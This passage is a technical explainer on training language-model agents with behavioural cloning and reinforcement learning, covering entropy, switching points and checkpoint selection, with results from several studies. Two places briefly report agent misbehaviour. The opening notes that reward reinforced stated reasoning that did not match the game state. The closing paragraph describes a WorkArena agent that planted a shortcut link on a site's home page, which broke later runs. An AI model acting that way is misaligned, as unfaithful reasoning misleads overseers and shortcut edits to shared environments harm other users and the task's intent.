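Reinforcement learning also left some hallucinations in place. The reward depended mostly on the outcome, so when a successful attempt contained reasoning that didn't match the state of the game, training reinforced that reasoning too. A rising success rate is therefore not evidence that an agent's stated reasons have become more accurate. In Sokoban, the written reasoning also became shorter, falling from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps.

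### What separates the two groups

The next table puts the online experiments that compared both starting points side by side.

| Environment | Untrained (%) | Reinforcement learning only (%) | Cloning, then reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, WebAgent-R1 | 6.1 | Slightly below 6.1 | 33.9 |
| BrowseComp, InfoAgent | 1.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| BrowseComp-ZH, InfoAgent | 10.4 | 15.8 | 18.7 |
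| Xbench-DS, InfoAgent | 20.0 | 33.3 | 35.3 |
| WebShop, Flan-T5 | 10.3 | 42.55 | 49.6 |

How often the model succeeded before training explains part of the pattern. Within InfoAgent, where the model and training were the same, cloning helped less as the starting accuracy rose. Two results outside the table also fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues' ALFWorld model already solved over a third of its tasks and needed no separate cloning stage. In the CAFT experiments, the untrained model solved nearly half, and cloning the expert's runs gave no advantage on unseen tasks after reinforcement learning.

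But the starting rate can't explain why the WebShop agent went from 10.3% to 42.55% without demonstrations while the WebAgent-R1 agent, starting from 6.1%, learned nothing. Differences in set-up probably matter more. The WebShop agent chose from valid actions and earned partial credit, whereas the WebAgent-R1 agent had to write its own commands and earned no more for an almost finished task than for a useless attempt. The two experiments also used different models and algorithms, so comparing them can't establish the cause. Running WebAgent-R1 without cloning, but with a command filter and partial credit, would directly test whether the set-up matters.

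Before collecting any demonstrations, a builder can find out which situation applies by having the untrained model attempt a sample of the training tasks eight times each, with the same filter and reward that training will use. If the rewards vary between attempts at the same task for most tasks, it makes sense to try reinforcement learning directly. If most tasks get the same reward on every attempt because the commands are malformed, a filter or a small penalty takes the least work to try, followed by cloning on the command format. If the commands are valid but the attempts all fail, the agent needs easier tasks, partial credit or demonstrations of how to do the work.

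## How much to clone before reinforcement learning begins

A builder who clones demonstrations has to decide when to stop. With too little cloning, almost every attempt fails, so reinforcement learning has almost no successes to reinforce. With too much, the agent makes nearly the same attempt at a task every time. Its attempts at that task then either all succeed or all fail, so reinforcement learning can't compare successful attempts with failed ones.

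### Policy entropy

Policy entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over its options. If option $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

in units called nats. Suppose an agent is looking for a knife and has time to open only one of four containers. In the demonstrations the knife was usually in drawer 1, but in this room it is in cabinet 3. The probabilities are invented.

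| Policy | Drawer 1 | Each of the other three | Entropy (nats) | Chance that eight attempts include cabinet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 90% |
| Lightly cloned | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 57% |
| Heavily cloned | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 8% |

The heavily cloned agent does best in rooms like those in the demonstrations. In this room it will probably never find the knife, so reinforcement learning can't correct it.

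Papers usually report the average entropy per token, which is low because most tokens are nearly certain once a command has begun. In *What Broke & Why*, a search agent's average fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps of reinforcement learning, and the agent stopped exploring. Some decline is normal, because rewarding successful behaviour concentrates probability on it, but a clone that starts with low entropy has less of it to lose before it stops exploring. High entropy isn't good in itself, since a model that writes gibberish also has high entropy.

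*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) tracked a Qwen model through cloning and reinforcement learning. As cloning increased from 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the demonstrations, entropy before reinforcement learning fell from 0.227 to 0.120 nats. Entropy collapsed further during reinforcement learning with GRPO, most severely in the models with the most cloning. The average final score was 0.671 with 2.9 passes, 0.608 with 3.8 and 0.481 with 5.8.

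Stopping too early can also hurt results. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) started reinforcement learning from four checkpoints of one supervised run. The results improved sharply at about 2,000 supervised steps, peaked near 3,000 and then levelled off, with little sign of harm from further training. Both experiments used reasoning problems, and their results differ on how much harm extra cloning does.

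*Agent-Omit* (2026), which covers five agent environments, warns that excessive cloning can make the later reinforcement learning collapse. It bases this warning on practical experience and gives no figures. It still uses five passes over the WebShop dataset because it is small, so a fixed number of passes is a poor rule.

### Splitting the compute for a web agent

The most thorough test of the switching point in agents comes from Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*. They treated the two stages as competing uses of one compute budget:

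1. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model attempted the training tasks. The researchers kept only its successful runs but counted the compute spent on the failures too.
2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model cloned those runs, and they saved checkpoints at regular intervals.
3. They started GRPO from several of the checkpoints and added the cost of its rollouts and updates to the total.

The study covered 1,370 training configurations, varying ten settings such as the learning rate and sampling temperature. Repeating each one many times wasn't feasible, so the researchers used bootstrapping. They drew a random sample of the finished runs, noted which setting had produced the best one, and repeated this 1,000 times. If a setting comes out best in most of the samples, its result probably isn't due to one lucky run.

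On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks that take two to five steps, cloning alone reached its best score on unseen tasks after about 11 exaFLOPs, or $11 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. Cloning followed by reinforcement learning reached the same score with about 6 exaFLOPs, 45% less. It worked best to switch early, but not immediately. The paper doesn't give a single number for the best time to switch, but the 6 exaFLOPs cover both stages, so the cloning in that run must have used well under 55% of the compute that cloning alone needed to reach its best score.

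The table gives success rates in per cent. "New goals" are new versions of the training tasks.

| Model | MiniWoB++, new goals | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new goals | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 29.5 | 36.4 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | 43.5 | 43.5 | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| 8B, cloning only | 55.2 | 56.7 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| 8B, cloning then reinforcement learning | 67.2 | 63.3 | 35.4 | 28.8 |
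| 70B demonstrator | 63.2 | 61.9 | 36.0 | 44.0 |

Cloning followed by reinforcement learning produced the best 8-billion-parameter agent on every reported measure. But on new WorkArena tasks, it was only 2.4 points ahead of cloning alone, and each score has a standard error of 2.0. Fourteen of the 33 WorkArena tasks stayed completely unsolved. On those, the demonstrator's limits or the scarcity of rewards left the agent with too little to learn from, and switching to reinforcement learning earlier or later wouldn't necessarily help.

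The 45% saving describes better-than-typical runs. It is based on the average of the best two of ten reinforcement-learning runs, which started from a cloning run in the top tenth. The figure also leaves out the search for good settings, so a builder who can afford only one run may save less.

The search showed that the best settings depend on how much cloning came first. Showing the agent error messages after invalid actions helped a model with no cloning but not a cloned one, probably because cloning had already removed many common errors. Concentrating training on tasks of a chosen difficulty also helped only without cloning. The best discount rate, which controls how much later rewards count, was above 0.9 with little or no cloning and around 0.5 after a lot of it.

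Vattikonda and colleagues suspect that entropy explains these differences. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of cloning, then declined slowly. If other agents follow this pattern, stopping cloning slightly sooner will preserve little extra variety. Some of the early drop is probably useful, because it comes from the model no longer issuing commands that the browser can't execute.

### A better clone gains less but can still finish ahead

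In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained DataMind, an agent that answers questions about spreadsheets and databases by writing Python or SQL. They trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on demonstrations for different numbers of passes, then applied reinforcement learning. More passes reduced the gain from reinforcement learning, but the models with better scores before it still had better scores afterward.

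DataMind concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between starting points but rarely reverses their order. The Qwen experiment above is a counterexample. WebAgent-R1 is a weaker one, because its clone with long reasoning started ahead and finished only slightly behind. The DataMind comparison used only 240 test questions, so it can't separate checkpoints that differ by a few points. But it shows that a smaller gain from reinforcement learning is not in itself a reason to clone less, since a model that improves from 60% to 65% is still better than one that improves from 30% to 55%.

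Qiao and colleagues also replaced the sharp switch with a gradual one. After an initial cloning stage, they trained on a weighted sum of the two losses,

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{cloning}} + (1-\gamma)L_{\text{RL}},$$

and lowered $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.05 as training went on. If all the attempts at a task succeeded or all failed, only the cloning loss applied to it, so the model could still learn from a demonstration of a task it never solved. The software ignored any attempt that included a turn with no valid code or answer. The table gives average results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

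| Training | Solved on one attempt (%) | Solved at least once in three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.0 | 71.7 |
| Cloning only | 62.5 | 73.7 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 63.4 | 75.5 |
| Cloning, then both losses together | 68.1 | 79.1 |

The sharp switch improved on cloning alone by less than one point, and the gradual one by 5.6 points. The sharp switch was also less stable than these scores indicate. Training with it, or with reinforcement learning only, collapsed so easily that the researchers ran many trials and picked a good checkpoint from them.

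Lowering $\gamma$ gradually kept training stable and entropy fairly high. In exploratory runs without the initial cloning stage, the reward fell almost continuously with $\gamma = 0$. With $\gamma$ fixed at 0.2, it rose unsteadily and then collapsed. With $\gamma$ fixed at a high value, the reward rose briefly and then declined, and entropy collapsed. The researchers think the constant imitation kept the policy from moving beyond the expert's behavior, especially since all the demonstrations came from one model.

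### POPE and ASTER: what the demonstrations contain

The effect of cloning on exploration depends on the demonstrations as well as on how long the model trains on them. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model almost never solved. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these problems raised its success rate on single attempts from 0.6% to 13.6%. A model cloned on human-written solutions scored 2.0%, and one cloned on the opening of a human solution followed by the model's own successful completion scored 5.1%.

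The paper is unclear about whether those two scores include later reinforcement learning. When a separate experiment applied reinforcement learning to the second kind of clone, entropy collapsed and stayed low, and the model solved practically no more of the hard problems than it would have without cloning. Stopping the cloning early didn't work either, because it left a high-entropy model that couldn't reliably write in its own style or in the style of the human solutions.

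When Qu and colleagues added an entropy bonus to ordinary reinforcement learning, entropy rose out of control and the model did not solve any more of the hard problems.

These are reasoning tasks with no environment, so the model had no commands to learn. The human solutions also differed greatly from how it usually reasons. The result is therefore stronger evidence against cloning unfamiliar reasoning than against cloning short household commands.

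*ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) also studied mathematics, but with a model that could run Python code as it reasoned. The researchers had 45,000 successful runs by a 20-billion-parameter model. They cloned different subsets of these runs, then applied the same reinforcement learning in each case. The best final model came from cloning only the 4,000 runs with at least nine tool calls. Cloning the full set gave the second-best model, followed by cloning the 37,000 runs with at most five calls and the 22,000 with at most one.

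The model that cloned runs with many tool calls kept the highest entropy throughout reinforcement learning. Such runs show a model testing an idea, reading the result and changing course, whereas a run with one call often shows it reasoning to an answer and then checking it. Models that cloned two existing datasets, in which most runs had only one or two calls, did no better than a model with no cloning.

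The amount of training could explain part of the entropy difference. If each subset had the usual six passes in batches of 128, the 4,000 runs gave about 190 updates and the full set about 2,100. The number of updates can't explain the whole ranking, because the full set had the most and still came second. Runs with many tool calls may also come from harder problems, so the number of calls isn't necessarily what helped.

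*ASTER* shows that a model's score straight after cloning can be a misleading guide to whether the demonstrations are worth keeping. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, its 4-billion-parameter model scored 72.7% before cloning, 54.6% after cloning and 85.0% after reinforcement learning.

### Posterior behavioural cloning: keeping plausible actions open

Ordinary cloning treats an action the demonstrator never took in a situation as one it never would take, which is often wrong when there are few demonstrations. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* analyzes this problem in environments small enough to count every situation. If the demonstrator visited situation $s$ $T(s)$ times and chose action $a$ on $T(s,a)$ of those visits, ordinary cloning gives $a$ the probability $T(s,a)/T(s)$. An action never seen in $s$ therefore gets probability zero there, and reinforcement learning that relies on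 the clone's own attempts never tries it.

The alternative starts by assuming that every way of behaving is equally likely, updates on the demonstrations, and averages over what the demonstrator might plausibly do:

$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A},$$

where $A$ is the number of possible actions. Suppose there are four containers and the demonstrator opened drawer 1 on both of its two visits. Ordinary cloning gives drawer 1 a probability of 1. The formula gives it 3/6, or 50%, and each other container 1/6, or about 17%. If the demonstrator had opened drawer 1 on all of 200 visits, the formula would give it 98.5% and each of the others 0.5%. The policy explores where the evidence is thin and imitates where it is strong. Adding the same amount of random noise everywhere would also keep actions open, but it would cause mistakes at steps the agent already knows.

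In practice, the method mixes a little of this policy into the ordinary clone. The paper proves that, with a suitable weight, the mixture has the same performance guarantee before reinforcement learning as the clone, up to a constant factor. The weight is at most one divided by the number of steps in a run, so in a 30-step task, an unseen container to which the formula gives a 17% probability gets about 0.6% or less in the mixture. An agent that makes thousands of attempts will still try that container.

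The experiments used robots, not language models. The method trains several predictors on resampled demonstrations, measures how much they disagree, and adds that much noise to the demonstrated movements. After 1,000 practice attempts, a procedure that picks the most promising of several sampled actions succeeded 74.2% of the time on a simulated lifting task when it started from a clone trained this way, compared with 59.4% when it started from an ordinary clone. On two other tasks, the scores were 75.0% against 70.3% and 52.4% against 44.8%. Uniform noise did better than the method on one of these two tasks, scoring 77.9%.

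A little noise can be added to a movement, but not to a command such as "open drawer 1". A language model also gives every command a nonzero probability, though one in a million has much the same effect as zero. Spreading probability over all possible text would mostly produce invalid commands, so a version of the method for language models would have to spread it over admissible actions. One untested possibility is to train several clones on resampled demonstrations and, where they disagree, add each clone's choice to the training data.

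### Action guidance during reinforcement learning

A builder can also keep the demonstrations out of the cloning loss and use them only when the agent is stuck. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, do this with recorded actions that need no written reasoning. Their method, ActGuide-RL, works as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task several times without help. If any attempt succeeds, training proceeds as usual.
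2. If they all fail, the software adds the first few recorded actions to the prompt as a reference plan, and the agent tries again.
3. A binary search finds the smallest number of actions that leads to a success.
4. The agent trains on the guided and unguided attempts together. For guided attempts, the update compares each token's probability without the plan to its probability with it, so that the agent learns to act well when the plan is absent.

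The method was tested on search agents. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four sets of search questions, then on two tests unrelated to search, GPQA (science questions) and IFEval (following instructions).

| Training | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | XBench | BrowseComp-ZH | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 25.2 | 12.1 | 18.0 | 15.3 | 35.5 | 81.3 |
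| ActGuide-RL, no cloning | 35.9 | 39.9 | 37.0 | 20.4 | 36.9 | 83.0 |
| Cloning only | 35.0 | 31.2 | 25.0 | 25.6 | 29.2 | 77.8 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 36.9 | 32.2 | 17.0 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 76.3 |
| Cloning, then ActGuide-RL | 40.8 | 37.1 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 29.6 | 77.4 |

Guidance without any cloning did about as well on GAIA as cloning followed by reinforcement learning. It did better on two other benchmarks and worse on BrowseComp-ZH, and it avoided the drop on the unrelated tests. The cloned model was trained on a limited set of demonstrations, and Ji and colleagues say they weren't trying to beat a comprehensive cloning recipe.

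Guiding the agent on every task instead of only after failures lowered its accuracy on GAIA from 35.9% to 24.3%, below that of reinforcement learning alone. Mixing 10% irrelevant actions into the recordings did no clear harm, but mixing in 20% lowered accuracy to 29.1%.

Like cloning, the method could teach hallucinated actions if the recorded actions depend on information that the agent can't see. Using as few recorded actions as possible limits this risk but doesn't eliminate it. The paper reports accuracy but doesn't report whether the agent had grounds for its actions.

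### Choosing a checkpoint

These experiments give no switching point that a builder can copy, so it is worth running a small version of the web-agent study.

1. **Save checkpoints during cloning.** Keep the untrained model too, and save more often near the start, where entropy may fall fastest.
2. **Test each checkpoint before reinforcement learning.** Use held-out tasks with the deployed prompt and action filter. Record the success rate on single attempts, the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts, the invalid-action rate and the entropy. Keep the prompts and sampling temperature the same, or the entropies won't be comparable.
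3. **Run a short reinforcement-learning trial from each promising checkpoint.** Give each the same number of rollouts, and at least two random seeds if possible. Try a few settings from each, because settings tuned on a heavily cloned model may handicap a lightly cloned one.
4. **Compare the trials on held-out tasks.** In the CAFT experiments, a cloned start earned more reward on training tasks but had no advantage on unseen ones. Extend the best two trials before choosing.

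Reinforcement learning builds on an agent's successful attempts, so it helps to measure how many tasks the agent solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose one checkpoint solves 30% of tasks on a single attempt and 35% at least once in 64, while an earlier checkpoint solves 20% and 70%. The later checkpoint is the better agent today, but the earlier one is probably the better start for reinforcement learning because it solves twice as many tasks at least once. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) supports this choice. Supervised checkpoints' success over 64 attempts had a rank correlation of at least 0.90 with their performance after reinforcement learning, well above the correlation for single-attempt success.

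The loss on held-out demonstrations predicted the ranking about as well, but only among models trained on the same dataset. That loss predicted agents' performance badly in Caccia and colleagues' experiments, so it shouldn't replace live tests.

As a rule of thumb, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends improving the demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning if the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in 64 attempts is less than 1.5 times the share it solves in one. In the example, the later checkpoint fails this test and the earlier one passes. The rule doesn't work for strong agents, because a model that solves more than 67% of tasks in one attempt can never pass.

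The trials can go wrong in several recognisable ways:

| What the builder sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Most groups fail completely, with many malformed commands | Too little cloning, or no filter | A later checkpoint, or a filter |
| Single-attempt success is moderate, but many attempts solve hardly any more tasks | Too much cloning, or demonstrations that are too alike | An earlier checkpoint, or more varied demonstrations |
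| Entropy keeps falling while held-out success stays flat | The policy is settling on one routine | An earlier checkpoint, or a cloning loss that fades out |
| Entropy jumps and the replies become incoherent | Unstable updates, or too large an entropy bonus | Smaller updates, or no bonus |
| Training reward rises but held-out success doesn't | The agent is learning patterns specific to the training tasks | More varied tasks, or a different starting point |
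| Tool calls dwindle to one or two per task | The agent has stopped using feedback | Demonstrations with longer exchanges |

Strong early results in a trial can be misleading. In *E3-TIR* (2026), which trained models to use tools, cloned models began reinforcement learning strongly but later stagnated or collapsed, and their entropy fell sharply. When the researchers grouped attempts by similarity of reasoning, the cloned model's attempts formed far fewer groups late in training than an uncloned model's did at the same step. A builder can roughly check this by reading eight attempts at one task and counting the distinct lines of reasoning.

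The environment also has to be reset between trials. Vattikonda and colleagues found that one of their agents in WorkArena learned to put a link to an order form on its home page instead of finding the form through the catalogue. The link remained in later sessions, and changes like this caused other agents to fail. Without a reset, a checkpoint could look worse only because its trial ran second.
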